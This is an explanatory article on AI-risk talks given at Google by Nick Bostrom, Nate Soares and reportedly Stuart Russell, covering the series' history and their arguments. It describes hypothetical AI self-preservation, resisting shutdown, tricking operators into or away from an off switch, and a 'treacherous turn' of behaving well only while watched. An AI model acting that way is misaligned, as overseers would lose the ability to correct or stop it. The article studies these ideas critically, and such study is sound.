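# AI risk talks in the Talks at Google series, from Nick Bostrom to Stuart Russell

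## The Talks at Google series and the company in 2014

Talks at Google is a speaker series in which authors, scientists, performers and politicians visit Google to address its employees. The company puts most recordings on YouTube. A few speakers have used their talks to argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could one day become more capable than people and escape their control. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made that case in September 2014, shortly after publishing *Superintelligence*, a book on the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit research group in Berkeley, spoke on a related technical problem in a talk that appeared in 2017. The computer scientist Stuart Russell reportedly spoke about his book *Human Compatible* in 2019.

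These talks are of more interest than most book tour stops because their audience worked at Google, which was spending heavily to build AI. It is hard to establish whether the talks changed any listeners' minds.

### How the series works

Employees run the series. Volunteers host the events in offices around the world, and the talks have been open to anyone at Google since the beginning, according to *Talks at Google*, a post on the company's blog (Leoni, 2017).

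Google has given two dates for the start of the series. *1000 @Google Talks videos now on YouTube* (Choung, 2011) dates it to the autumn of 2005, when some employees noticed how many remarkable people were already visiting the company. They set up a regular program called Authors@Google, which opened with the writers Malcolm Gladwell and James Surowiecki. Leoni and Google's page for the series both give 2006. The earlier date seems more likely, because Choung was one of the volunteers and another employee, who helped found the series, also gave 2005 in a Google post about its spread to other offices. The later date may reflect when the talks became easy for outsiders to find. In May 2006, *Google Speaker Series on video* (Franks, 2006), a help page at the University of California, Los Angeles, linked to Authors@Google recordings on Google Video, the company's video site. The YouTube channel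 dates from that December.

Franks listed a second series, Google TechTalks, which covered science, engineering and many other subjects, so a talk described as "at Google" may not be part of Talks at Google.

Google first filmed talks for its staff. McCurley (2007), in *Videos of talks*, explained that the company taped most talks so that employees who had a scheduling conflict or worked in another city could watch them later. Speakers could then choose to release the video to the public. Google has since written on its page for the series that all the talks are on YouTube, but in the channel's description it writes only that it "often" records and releases them, so the public archive is probably missing some events.

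Showing a live talk in other offices took some improvising at first. When the linguist Noam Chomsky spoke at the new Boston office in 2008, an employee carried video equipment up from New York, and the hosts held the event in a café with the refrigerators unplugged to cut the noise. By 2011 Google had its own video-calling system. Employees in more than 25 offices tuned in that year to hear the novelist George R.R. Martin, in the first of the talks that Google streamed live to the public. So when Bostrom visited, the people in the room were only part of the possible audience inside the company.

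Choung's team uploaded its 1,000th video in March 2011, and by June 2017 Leoni counted more than 4,000 events, with about 12 more each week. If nearly every early event had a video, the series averaged roughly nine events a week between those dates. At that pace, Google employees could have attended several other talks in the week of Bostrom's lecture.

In May 2025 the YouTube channel had 2.37 million subscribers, 310 million views and about 5,650 videos, according to *Talks at Google YouTube Channel Stats* by vidIQ, a company that tracks YouTube channels. That is about 55,000 views per video, but a few celebrity visits raise the average, so it is a poor guide to a typical talk. In 2011 Choung named the comedian Conan O'Brien's visit as the most viral.

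The pace has since dropped. At twelve talks a week from mid-2017, the channel would have gained well over 4,000 videos by May 2025, but its total was only about 1,650 above Leoni's count of events. Either Google held far fewer talks or it published a much smaller share of them. By May 2025 it was uploading one or two videos a week. In February 2025 the channel drew about 20,000 views a day, less than half its average of about 46,000 since it opened in December 2006.

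The series still runs, at least as a podcast. On October 27, 2026, Google released the podcast's fifth episode of the year, in which the psychologist Deepika Chopra discusses a book on optimism. The podcast had 105 episodes in 2024, its busiest year, according to Play Podcasts' directory page *Talks at Google*. Neither number is a count of new talks, because the podcast draws on the YouTube videos and has often replayed old ones.

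An invitation to speak is not an endorsement by the company. In its standard notice, which appears on the Apple Podcasts page for *Talks at Google* and elsewhere, Google states that guests' opinions are "solely their own" and do not necessarily represent Google's. Companies routinely print such notices, so the guest list is better evidence. The volunteers hosted Christopher Hitchens on *God Is Not Great* and the pastor Tim Keller on *The Reason for God*, as well as Barack Obama and Ron Paul. These guests' views conflict, and Choung described the aim as catching the popular and intellectual mood of the time. Bostrom's invitation shows that some employees thought a book about dangerous AI would interest their colleagues, but not what Google's managers believed.

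### Google's position in AI

There is better evidence about the managers in what they bought and whom they hired. Google was then expanding its work in machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program improves at a task by adjusting itself to data. Older software followed rules written by a programmer.

In December 2012 Google hired the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose books include *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He joined as a director of engineering to work on machine learning and language processing, The Next Web reported in *Renowned futurist Ray Kurzweil joins Google to work on machine learning* (2012). According to *Famed futurist to direct engineering at Google* (2012), Kurzweil hoped to turn the next decade's "unrealistic" visions into reality, and recalled predicting self-driving cars in 1999. The appointment was unusual because Kurzweil was well known as an advocate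 of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology.

Google made a much bigger commitment when it paid more than $600 million for DeepMind, a London start-up with no commercial products. DeepMind's stated aim was to build "powerful general-purpose learning algorithms", as the news agency AFP reported that January in *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). According to New Atlas, Facebook, which had just announced an AI center with New York University, had also been in talks to buy the company, and Google's chief executive, Larry Page, closed the deal. Google had also recently bought the robot maker Boston Dynamics.

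The roboticist Murray Shanahan, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*, said DeepMind was interested in deep learning and reinforcement learning. Deep learning trains large layered networks to find patterns, which suited a company with as much data as Google. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually comes to choose the actions that earn more of it. Someone else defines that reward, and much of what the speakers later argued concerns what happens when the definition is wrong and the program is very good at earning the reward.

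As part of the deal, Google reportedly promised to set up an ethics board. New Atlas and The Christian Science Monitor both reported this in January 2014, but they relied on a single outlet, The Information, whose reporters wrote that DeepMind had pushed for the board and that the board would devise rules for how Google could use the technology. Later that year, 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* drew on a magazine profile of DeepMind's co-founder to report that the work was under way and that the board would consider the dangers of AI. Some researchers thought the board was premature. One told Re/code that the field was a very long way from needing to worry about such things.

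The board's membership was still secret in 2017, according to Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups*. Another DeepMind co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman, said that year that the board's subject was artificial general intelligence, meaning a system able to handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can, and that this problem was 10 to 30 years off. Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* recounts a gathering at the rocket company SpaceX, in a passage that appears in *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The reviewer identifies the gathering as a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, which was probably the same body. Elon Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans there. Both then backed a rival, OpenAI, and Hassabis felt double-crossed.

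There is fairly good evidence that a board was promised, but the reports give no sign that it restrained anything Google did. About eight months before Bostrom's lecture, the DeepMind deal had already introduced Google's leadership to the idea that advanced AI might need special oversight. This is evidence against crediting the talks with introducing the subject to the company.

The people warning about AI risk had very little money by comparison. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, put the annual budgets of Soares's institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford, at about $1 million each. The price of DeepMind would have funded both at that rate for some 300 years. Groups of that size could not hope to build advanced AI themselves or outbid the companies building it, but they could try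 to persuade the engineers. A free lecture at Google, recorded for colleagues to watch later, was an obvious way to do so, even though most of the employees who might attend did not work on AI.

### What the speakers meant by their terms

Bostrom uses *superintelligence* to mean a system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. A chess program that beats the world champion does not qualify, because it can only play chess. No superintelligence existed in 2014, and the talks were about what would happen if somebody built one.

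In these talks, *AI risk* means the danger that highly capable AI escapes human control, with effects up to human extinction. Elsewhere the term also covers other problems, from biased hiring software to lost jobs. The speakers worried mainly about systems that do exactly what their designers specified, which could cause such harm without any malice.

An *objective* is what a system is built to achieve. Engineers often write it as a *utility function*, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. When the outcomes of actions are uncertain, the system can compare actions by *expected utility*, the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

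A route planner in a car makes a good small example. Suppose its only objective is a short trip, so that each minute of driving counts as minus one. The main road takes 20 minutes on four days out of five and 40 minutes on the fifth, when there is a jam. Its expected utility is

$$0.8 \times (-20) + 0.2 \times (-40) = -24.$$

A side street always takes 22 minutes, which gives an expected utility of −22, so the planner picks it. Now suppose the side street runs past a primary school just as the children are leaving. The driver and everyone who lives there care about that, but the utility function contains only minutes. The children's safety has a weight of zero, so the planner will trade away any amount of it to save two minutes. Better traffic data would not help, because the planner has made no mistake about the traffic and has found the best route according to the utility function it was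 given.

In practice the harm is small, because the driver sees the children and turns around. This works only if a person notices the problem in time and can overrule the machine. The *control problem* is how to ensure that a machine more capable than people does what they want when they may no longer be able to notice a problem or overrule the machine.

*Alignment* means making an AI system's objectives match what people intend or value. It is one approach to the control problem; another is to restrict what the machine can do. For the route planner, alignment might mean adding a penalty for every school on the way. The designer would then have to decide how many extra minutes of travel are worth accepting to avoid a school, and would probably overlook other places, such as a hospital entrance or a street market, until someone complained. The definition also doesn't specify whose wishes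 count, and a driver who is late for work would choose a different penalty from a parent at the school gate.

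## Bostrom's 2014 lecture on superintelligence and the replies to it

The Future of Humanity Institute (2014) scheduled Bostrom's lecture for 1 p.m. on September 11, 2014, at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Boris Debic hosted it, and the recording went up on YouTube on September 22, according to the video's description as copied in the blog post *Nick Bostrom* (2014). Bostrom was touring with his book and gave roughly the same condensed version of it at each stop, so the book is the best written guide to what Google's employees heard. His talks and interviews over the following year add some examples.

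The video's description starts with gorillas, whose survival now depends more on what people do than on what gorillas do, because human brains have some abilities that other animals' brains lack. If machines came to exceed people in general intelligence, people could end up in the gorillas' position. People's one advantage is that they act first, by building the machines and choosing the starting conditions.

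### How machines might pass human level

Bostrom considered several routes to superintelligence. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, lists AI, fast software copies of human brains, genetic enhancement, links between brains and computers, and vast networks of people and machines. Bostrom thought AI was the most plausible route and expected digital minds to have enormous advantages over biological ones. An engineer can copy a program, edit it or give it more memory, but can't easily do any of that to a person.

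Bostrom was careful about dates, concluding only that human-level AI might well arrive within the lifetime of people then living. Khatchadourian (2015) reports in *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, that the median answer in Bostrom's poll of AI researchers gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050. Khatchadourian calls the poll unscientific, and individual experts disagreed widely. The computer scientist Richard Sutton put the chance of human-level AI by 2030 at 25%, and the chance that it would never arrive at 10%. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford thought it was "eons away".

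In a 2015 talk, transcribed in Amara's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom gave some physical reasons why AI progress wouldn't stop at human level. A neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor runs at a gigahertz or more, at least five million times faster. Signals move along nerves at no more than 100 meters per second, while the limit for a computer is the speed of light, about three million times faster. A brain also has to fit inside a skull, while a computer can fill a warehouse. These comparisons show that it is physically possible for machines to surpass human level, but not that anyone knows how to achieve it, since even the transistors in a cheap calculator are much faster than neurons.

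Bostrom also thought that people exaggerate how widely human intelligence varies. In a passage that appears in CSER's *Nick Bostrom TED talk*, he said they picture a scale with the village idiot at one end and Einstein far away at the other. To somebody building an AI, the two are probably close together, because their brains are almost identical. Researchers might take decades to advance AI from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then the village idiot, but pass Einstein soon afterwards. Slow progress would then be little comfort, because nothing would look alarming until the machines were close to superintelligence.

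### The intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, described an *intelligence explosion* in the 1960s. If a machine could outdo people at designing machines, it could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Bostrom put the idea into a rough equation, which Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, summarized for an online reading group:

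$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

*Optimization power* is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. *Recalcitrance* is how hard it is to make the system smarter. Bostrom's *crossover* is the point after which most of the effort comes from the system itself rather than its developers.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the equation. A system scores 1 when it is as good at AI research as its whole team of developers. The developers supply one unit of effort a year and recalcitrance is 10, so the score rises by 0.1 a year. The table compares this with what happens if the system takes over the research.

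| Effort per year | Recalcitrance | Time from 1 to 2 | Time from 50 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers only: 1 | 10 | 10 years | 500 years |
| System only: equal to its score | 10 | 7 years | 7 years |
| System and a growing number of copies: score squared | 10 | 5 years | 5 weeks |
| System only: equal to its score | 10 times its score | 10 years | 500 years |

The system's intelligence grows explosively if it can run more copies of itself as it improves and recalcitrance stays constant. But if each improvement makes the next one proportionally harder, a system that does all its own research improves no faster than it did under its developers. The equation separates the two quantities that people would have to estimate, but it doesn't predict which of these outcomes will happen.

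Bostrom described three speeds at which AI could go from human level to superintelligence: a slow takeoff over decades or centuries, a moderate one over months or years, and a fast one over minutes to days. He thought the moderate and fast takeoffs were likely enough to take seriously. The speed matters because in a fast takeoff people would have to rely on precautions they had already taken.

Several readers doubted his estimates. Brundage reports that Grace found surprisingly little evidence that a technology improves much faster when people spend more on it. A comment under *Superintelligence 6* called the case for a faster takeoff weak. Bostrom had suggested that an AI might advance suddenly by using spare computer hardware or existing human writing, but developers had probably used up much of both already, and either would give only a single boost. The economist Robin Hanson objected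 that intelligence is a collection of many mental skills, so there is no one place to improve it, and one project is unlikely to outrun the rest of the world. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suspected that growing complexity might stall AI's progress, as in the last row of the table. He pointed out that whales are not superintelligent even though they have bigger brains than people.

By late 2026 there was some direct evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research. That October, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI was writing most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to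 more computing power and organizational investment. But a month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

The strongest sign of acceleration came from OpenAI's data, which METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, analyzed in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. METR calculated that it had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

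The 88% figure suggests that Google DeepMind had not reached Bostrom's crossover, because people still supplied an essential part of the effort. Bostrom would expect OpenAI's faster progress if optimization power were rising, but extra chips or a good human idea could also explain it, and a lower loss need not bring a proportional gain in ability. AI was probably contributing to its own improvement by then, but it was still unclear whether recalcitrance would rise fast enough to cancel that contribution.

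### Why a superintelligence might be dangerous

A fast takeoff would matter less if many projects took off together, but Bostrom thought one might get far enough ahead to impose its goals on the world. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a post that reconstructs the book's argument as a list of premises, reasonably treats this "decisive strategic advantage" as a separate step, since someone could accept an intelligence explosion and still expect rival systems to keep one another in check. If a single system did win, the outcome would depend on its goals.

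Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence, by which he means the ability to achieve goals, can go with almost any final goal. If so, a very intelligent machine would not necessarily see for itself what is worth doing. Making a route planner better at finding roads, for instance, does not give it any concern for schoolchildren. Brundage's example is a mind as intelligent as Einstein's whose only ambition is to count the blades of grass in a yard. That would be bizarre in a person, but it involves no contradiction, and an engineer might build such a mind by accident.

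Bostrom's second thesis is that some *instrumental goals* help with almost any final goal, so even a grass-counting machine might be harmful. He names self-preservation, protecting current goals from change, becoming smarter, perfecting technology and acquiring resources. The machine counts more reliably if nobody switches it off or reprograms it to mow the lawn, and with more computers it can check its count again. It could pursue these goals without disliking people, who would just be in its way or using materials it could use.

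Eurisko, an early program, showed how strange the pursuit of a simple objective can get. In 1981, Khatchadourian recounts, it learned a naval war game by playing about ten thousand matches. It chose a fleet of thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them expendable, and decisively beat its human opponents at a national tournament. Its opponents insisted on new rules, but Eurisko won again the next year by sinking its own damaged ships. It did not try to preserve itself or gather resources, so it is evidence that programs can find unexpected solutions, not that they develop instrumental goals. Bostrom worries about an equally single-minded system that can act outside a game.

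More careful instructions may not help much. If the goal is to make people smile, the system could paralyze their faces into grins. If the designer forbids it to touch the facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If the goal is happiness, it could put electrodes in people's pleasure centers. Testing might not reveal the problem either. A weak AI might cooperate only because doing so serves its goal while people can still stop it, then quit once they can't, which Bostrom calls the *treacherous turn*. Until then, an engineer would see only good behavior and could not tell whether the system shared people's goals.

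Ben Goertzel, who leads an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence, accepted much of Bostrom's argument but rejected its alarming conclusion. In *Superintelligence*, an essay on Bostrom's book and related work, Goertzel (2015) wrote that something possible in principle may be fantastically unlikely. For example, physics permits a person's head to turn spontaneously into a robotic three-headed chicken that admires Chairman Mao, but nobody worries about it. He raised the same objection about instrumental goals, which Bostrom expects a "broad spectrum" of intelligent systems to pursue. Goertzel asked whether that meant 10% of systems or 0.01%, since nobody knew enough to say.

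Despite the chicken example, the orthogonality thesis still refutes the assumption that intelligence guarantees good goals, and Bostrom needs it only for that. But Goertzel is right that the thesis doesn't show how likely disaster is. He also pointed out that engineers will build and teach an AI, which will develop among people, rather than pick a mind at random from all possible minds. This is the better objection, and the treacherous turn only partly answers it. Teachers can shape the behavior they observe, but a system that behaves well under observation may still have learned something else. Goertzel saw no reason to think such a turn especially likely, and proposed experiments with weaker systems to look for the conditions that produce one.

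Goertzel also argued that absurd solutions such as the paralyzed smiles are a problem for systems that maximize a reward, not for AI in general. Perhaps a different sort of system could absorb human values by living with people. This offered little reassurance at Google, which had just paid a large sum for DeepMind, whose people were very good at building reward-maximizing systems. DeepMind's best-known program in 2014 had learned seven Atari games with no instruction except to improve its score, and it beat human players at three of them.

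### Keeping a superintelligence under control

Bostrom divided the possible precautions into two kinds. Some limit what a system can do, for example by cutting it off from the internet or shutting it down automatically at signs of trouble. Others shape its goals, by writing down its values or by having it work out what people would want on reflection. He regarded limits as a temporary help at best, because they have to hold against something smarter than their designers.

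Bostrom told Khatchadourian that limiting a superintelligence to answering questions, as an *oracle*, might not make it much safer, because there could be "agent-like processes within it". The restriction covers the form of the answer, not what the machine does to reach it. If someone asked whether a DeLorean could be turned into a time machine, the system might test hypotheses to find out, and it could use a police computer to impound a DeLorean for the purpose.

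Shaping the system's goals is harder, and Bostrom had no finished method for it. Brundage thought Bostrom explained well why simple approaches fail, but found that none of the better ones was developed enough to use soon. Brundage's main complaint was about policy. Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but says little about which are which or how to do it. He also wants AI projects to collaborate, and suggests that companies could invest in one another, but doesn't explain why competitors would agree. A Google engineer convinced by the lecture would have understood the problem well but had little idea what to ask the company to do.

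Bostrom's more specific proposals were drastic. He wrote that an international project to build superintelligence safely might have to isolate its scientists physically and limit their contact with the outside world to a single monitored channel. Goertzel considered this elitist and quoted the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who called it "the highway to tyranny". Goertzel also thought that Bostrom neglected how AI could help against other dangers, such as terrorists with engineered diseases. Delaying AI would prolong those dangers. Neither of them could offer much evidence for the probabilities that determine whether the harm from delay outweighs the benefit.

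### Kurzweil's question and the argument about timing

Questions began 45 minutes and 14 seconds into the recording. The first audience member to speak was Ray Kurzweil, whom Google had hired less than two years earlier. Three months after the lecture, on December 19, 2014, Time published his essay *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence*, a response to warnings about AI from two well-known thinkers.

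Kurzweil and Bostrom agreed that machines would probably overtake people, but differed over how smoothly it would go. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity, a transformation of the world by superhuman technology, in 2045. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he had also predicted that people would merge with their machines. His schedule would leave 16 years to notice and fix mistakes, and if people merged with machines, there might be no separate machine species to lose control to. Bostrom thought the gap between human-level and superhuman AI was more likely to be years than decades, and Goertzel, though a great optimist about AI, agreed. If they are right, there would be less time to fix mistakes, a danger Kurzweil's schedule leaves out.

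Bostrom also distrusted the 2029 date. According to Business Insider's *2029*, he observed that forecasters had kept placing true AI a couple of decades away. That is near enough to be exciting and far enough off to leave time for the inventions it still needs. The pattern is a good reason to doubt any particular date, although Kurzweil's looks far less extravagant in late 2026 than it did at the time of the lecture.

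Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle and had once answered Bostrom at a talk, objected that the discussion was premature. He granted that the field would eventually have to face these questions, but he had explored them decades earlier and concluded that the problem was too remote to think about productively. He told Khatchadourian that nobody responsible would predict "anything remotely like A.I." in the next five to ten years.

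Bostrom answered that making AI safe could take longer than making AI. The book opens with a flock of sparrows who want an owl to protect and advise them. Finding an owl egg looks so difficult that they put off learning how to tame an owl until they have an egg. Brundage made a similar point in his review, arguing that even if superintelligence was decades away, the safety problem was big enough to justify research now. Etzioni's position assumes both that AI is distant and that researchers will see it coming in time, and the second assumption is the weaker. In October 2014, the month after Bostrom's lecture, the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio predicted that it would take at least twenty years of basic research before a computer could describe the content of an image. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs. Poggio replied that the system only associated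 words with objects and did not understand what it saw. That may have been true, but he had still misjudged what machines would soon be able to do.

Etzioni's ten years ended in 2025. A year later, AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, so the problem is no longer too remote to study, whether or not one expects an intelligence explosion. Etzioni was more justified in asking for evidence, because in 2015 Bostrom could offer mostly analogies and abstract reasoning.

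Other listeners thought it was too late to worry, or pointless. At the Royal Society in London in 2015, a man in the audience told Bostrom that people couldn't even control simple computer worms and would have to work with AI, or for it. Bostrom replied that he was a little frustrated, because some people thought the problem hopeless and others thought it would solve itself, and both groups could conclude that they needn't do anything. Afterwards he talked to Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning who by then worked at Google. Hinton did not expect human-level AI before 2070, feared that governments would use it to terrorize people, and considered the problem hopeless. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

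## Soares and Russell on objectives and the off switch, 2017 to 2019

Bostrom's lecture described a problem but gave Google's engineers little to work on. Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave them something closer to a programming exercise, which was to write an objective for a machine that does one small job and lets people switch it off. Soares's *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017) includes an edited transcript of the talk, which drew on *The AI Alignment Problem* (2016), a Stanford lecture by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky.

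It is unclear whether Soares's talk belonged to the Talks at Google series. Soares called it only "a talk at Google", and Google had other lecture series. *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, a copy of the transcript on a forum for effective altruists, adds that the video is on YouTube, but this doesn't identify the series.

### The broom and the cauldron

Soares's example was Mickey Mouse in the film *Fantasia*, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Soares's *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, a set of slides with the same outline as the talk, gives the broom's utility function:

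$$U_{\text{broom}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cauldron is full} \\ 0 & \text{if the cauldron is empty} \end{cases}$$

The broom predicts the results of its possible actions and takes one with a high expected utility. Mickey ends up with a flood for two reasons.

One is that Mickey cares about things the function leaves out. In the slides, a flooded workshop is worth −10 to the human, a death −1,000,000 and a funny outcome +0.2, and there is "a whole lot more" that nobody has written down.

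The other reason is uncertainty. The broom can never score more than 1, but it also can't be quite sure that the cauldron is full, because the cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. If one more bucket raises the broom's confidence from 99.9% to 99.99%, that bucket adds 0.0009 to its expected utility, and the utility function has no penalty for fetching it. Mickey would consider the same bucket a mistake if it had even one chance in 10,000 of flooding the workshop. A small penalty per bucket would stop this broom, but Mickey would also need to think of every other resource it could use.

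Mickey's obvious remedy is to switch the broom off, but a capable broom, like Bostrom's grass-counting machine, has a reason to prevent that. Soares therefore tried adding a suspend button to the objective:

$$U_{\text{broom}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cauldron is full and the button is off} \\ 1 & \text{if the broom is suspended and the button is on} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

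The broom can probably suspend itself more easily than it can fill a cauldron, so it now expects a higher score if the button is pressed and has a reason to trick Mickey into pressing it. If suspension were harder, it would have a reason to keep him away from the button.

A designer can remove both incentives by adjusting the scores so that the broom expects the same utility whether the button is on or off. But this is equivalent to telling the broom that nobody will ever press the button. It won't tamper with the button, but it will approve a software update that deletes the button's code as useless, or build a helper that ignores the button. Soares wanted a broom that an operator could switch off, that had no preference about whether that happened, and that kept the switch working. MIRI had found no objective that achieved all three.

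Soares gave four propositions to explain why this work mattered:

- Goals and capabilities are independent, as in Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.
- Most objectives give a capable system Bostrom's instrumental goals, such as staying on.
- General-purpose AI is likely to gain ability quickly and by large amounts. Soares's example was Google buying a promising start-up and giving it huge numbers of chips.
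- Aligning advanced AI with people's interests looks difficult.

Soares supported the last proposition mainly with his own experience of working on such problems, which an outsider can't easily check. He also compared AI to a space probe, which engineers can repair from the ground only if the parts that receive repairs still work. The suspend button is better evidence than this comparison because any engineer in the audience could try to write a version that works.

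A present-day chatbot would know that Mickey doesn't want a flood, an objection Soares anticipated in a note to the transcript. He replied that a system's knowledge of people's wishes is part of its model of the world, which it can use to pursue any objective, including a bad one. He pointed to evolution, which selected people only for passing on their genes but produced people who understand this and use birth control. That is a single case, and engineers have more control over training than evolution had over people, but it shows that a selection process can produce a mind with different goals from the ones it selects for.

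On the effective altruists' forum, one reader complained that Soares had set aside consciousness, arguing that a future full of conscious AI systems might be good even if they didn't serve people. Another commenter replied that a system that truly shared human values would look after conscious machines too, but conscious machines would not necessarily do good.

### Russell's alternative to fixed objectives

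No recording or announcement of a 2019 Talks at Google event on Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* has turned up, so its date, host and audience questions are unknown. Russell spoke in February 2020 at Talks at GS, a separate series run by Goldman Sachs. The argument below comes from his book, his papers and an October 2019 interview on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast*.

Russell thought that Soares's broom had the same flaw as nearly all AI. In what he called the *standard model*, a person gives the machine an objective and the machine optimizes it. Suppose you tell a self-driving car to take you to the airport, and then the hospital calls to say that your child has been run over. A human driver would turn around, but a standard-model car would keep going because reaching the airport is its only objective. Russell didn't think that designers could solve this by writing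 better objectives, partly because people don't fully know their own preferences. For example, he had never tried durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, so he didn't know whether he would like it.

Russell's example of harm already under way was social media. He said that software that maximizes clicks had learned to push people toward extreme views, because extremists click more predictably. This is a plausible result of a bad objective, but Russell gave no data in the interview showing that it had happened.

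He proposed building machines on three principles, which he had presented in a TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017), and developed in the book:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about them is human behavior.

Behavior here includes everything people do, write and film. The machine would learn from it by *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which it watches someone act and infers what they are trying to get, instead of being given a reward to earn. A request for coffee is then just one piece of evidence about what a person wants. If the only gas station for 250 miles has no coffee, the machine should ask whether tea would do instead of crossing the desert to find some.

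### The off-switch game

A machine built this way may also have a reason to let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016), Russell and his co-authors worked out when it has one.

Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a stack of old papers, and doing so is worth $u$ to the owner. The robot can act without asking, for an expected utility of $E[u]$. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait, so the owner can press the off switch. If the owner knows $u$ and chooses well, the plan goes ahead only when $u$ is positive, so waiting is worth $E[\max(u,0)]$, which is at least as much as acting or switching off.

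Say the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the papers are junk, which makes $u$ equal to +10, and a 30% chance that they include tax records, which makes it −20. Then

$$\text{acting: } 0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times (-20) = 1$$

$$\text{deferring: } 0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 = 7.$$

Deferring is better for the robot because the owner's decision provides information about $u$. The robot would have no reason to leave itself exposed to a lightning strike that could cut its power, because the strike would provide no such information.

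Owners make mistakes, though. If this one makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, deferring is worth

$$7(1-e) - 6e = 7 - 13e,$$

which beats acting only while $e$ is below about 0.46. The owner could be wrong almost half the time and still be worth consulting. But that generous margin depends on how unsure the robot is:

| Robot's confidence that the papers are junk | Value of acting | Value of deferring to an owner who never errs | Owner's error rate above which acting is better |
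|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain what an outcome is worth gains nothing by asking its owner, and if the owner ever makes a mistake, the robot does worse by asking. Soares's broom is always in this position because it is certain what a full cauldron is worth.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not think a machine should always defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. Designers also can't simply make a machine as unsure as possible, because it would then be too unsure to choose useful actions, and the loss grows with the number of actions available. They worked out the effect of human error for one simple pattern, in which people err less often when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017)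 extended the analysis to any pattern of errors and any beliefs the robot might have, so the basic trade-off doesn't depend on the original pattern.

### Can a machine learn what people want?

The robot has to learn about $u$ from what its owner does, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone can't reveal $u$. Even if an observer could predict everything a person will do, the person might be fairly sensible and want roughly what they pursue, want the exact opposite and be hopeless at getting it, or act on reflex and want nothing at all. All three accounts fit the behavior perfectly, so further observation can't show which is right.

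Choosing the simplest theory that fits, as scientists usually do, doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that the reflex account is among the simplest, and that the account with reversed preferences is about as simple as the sensible one. A designer therefore has to add assumptions about how people go wrong, and no amount of observation can supply them.

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Russell replied with the example of the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Kasparov could logically have wanted to lose every game and been so irrational that he kept playing superb moves by mistake, but Russell thought this interpretation made the word "preference" meaningless. He proposed assuming *minimal rationality*, meaning that people generally make the obvious choice. Under that assumption, someone who takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal prefers the money.

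This assumption is sensible, but it is the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann said designers would need, and Russell allowed that the disagreement might be a matter of emphasis. Assuming minimal rationality works in the example of coal and cash, but a very capable machine would also have to judge what people want when the right choice isn't obvious, which is harder in practice. A machine that assumed Lee Sedol was rational would conclude that he wanted to lose to the Go program AlphaGo, although, as Russell himself noted, he played losing moves because he couldn't find the winning ones.

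### What happens when the machine has finished learning

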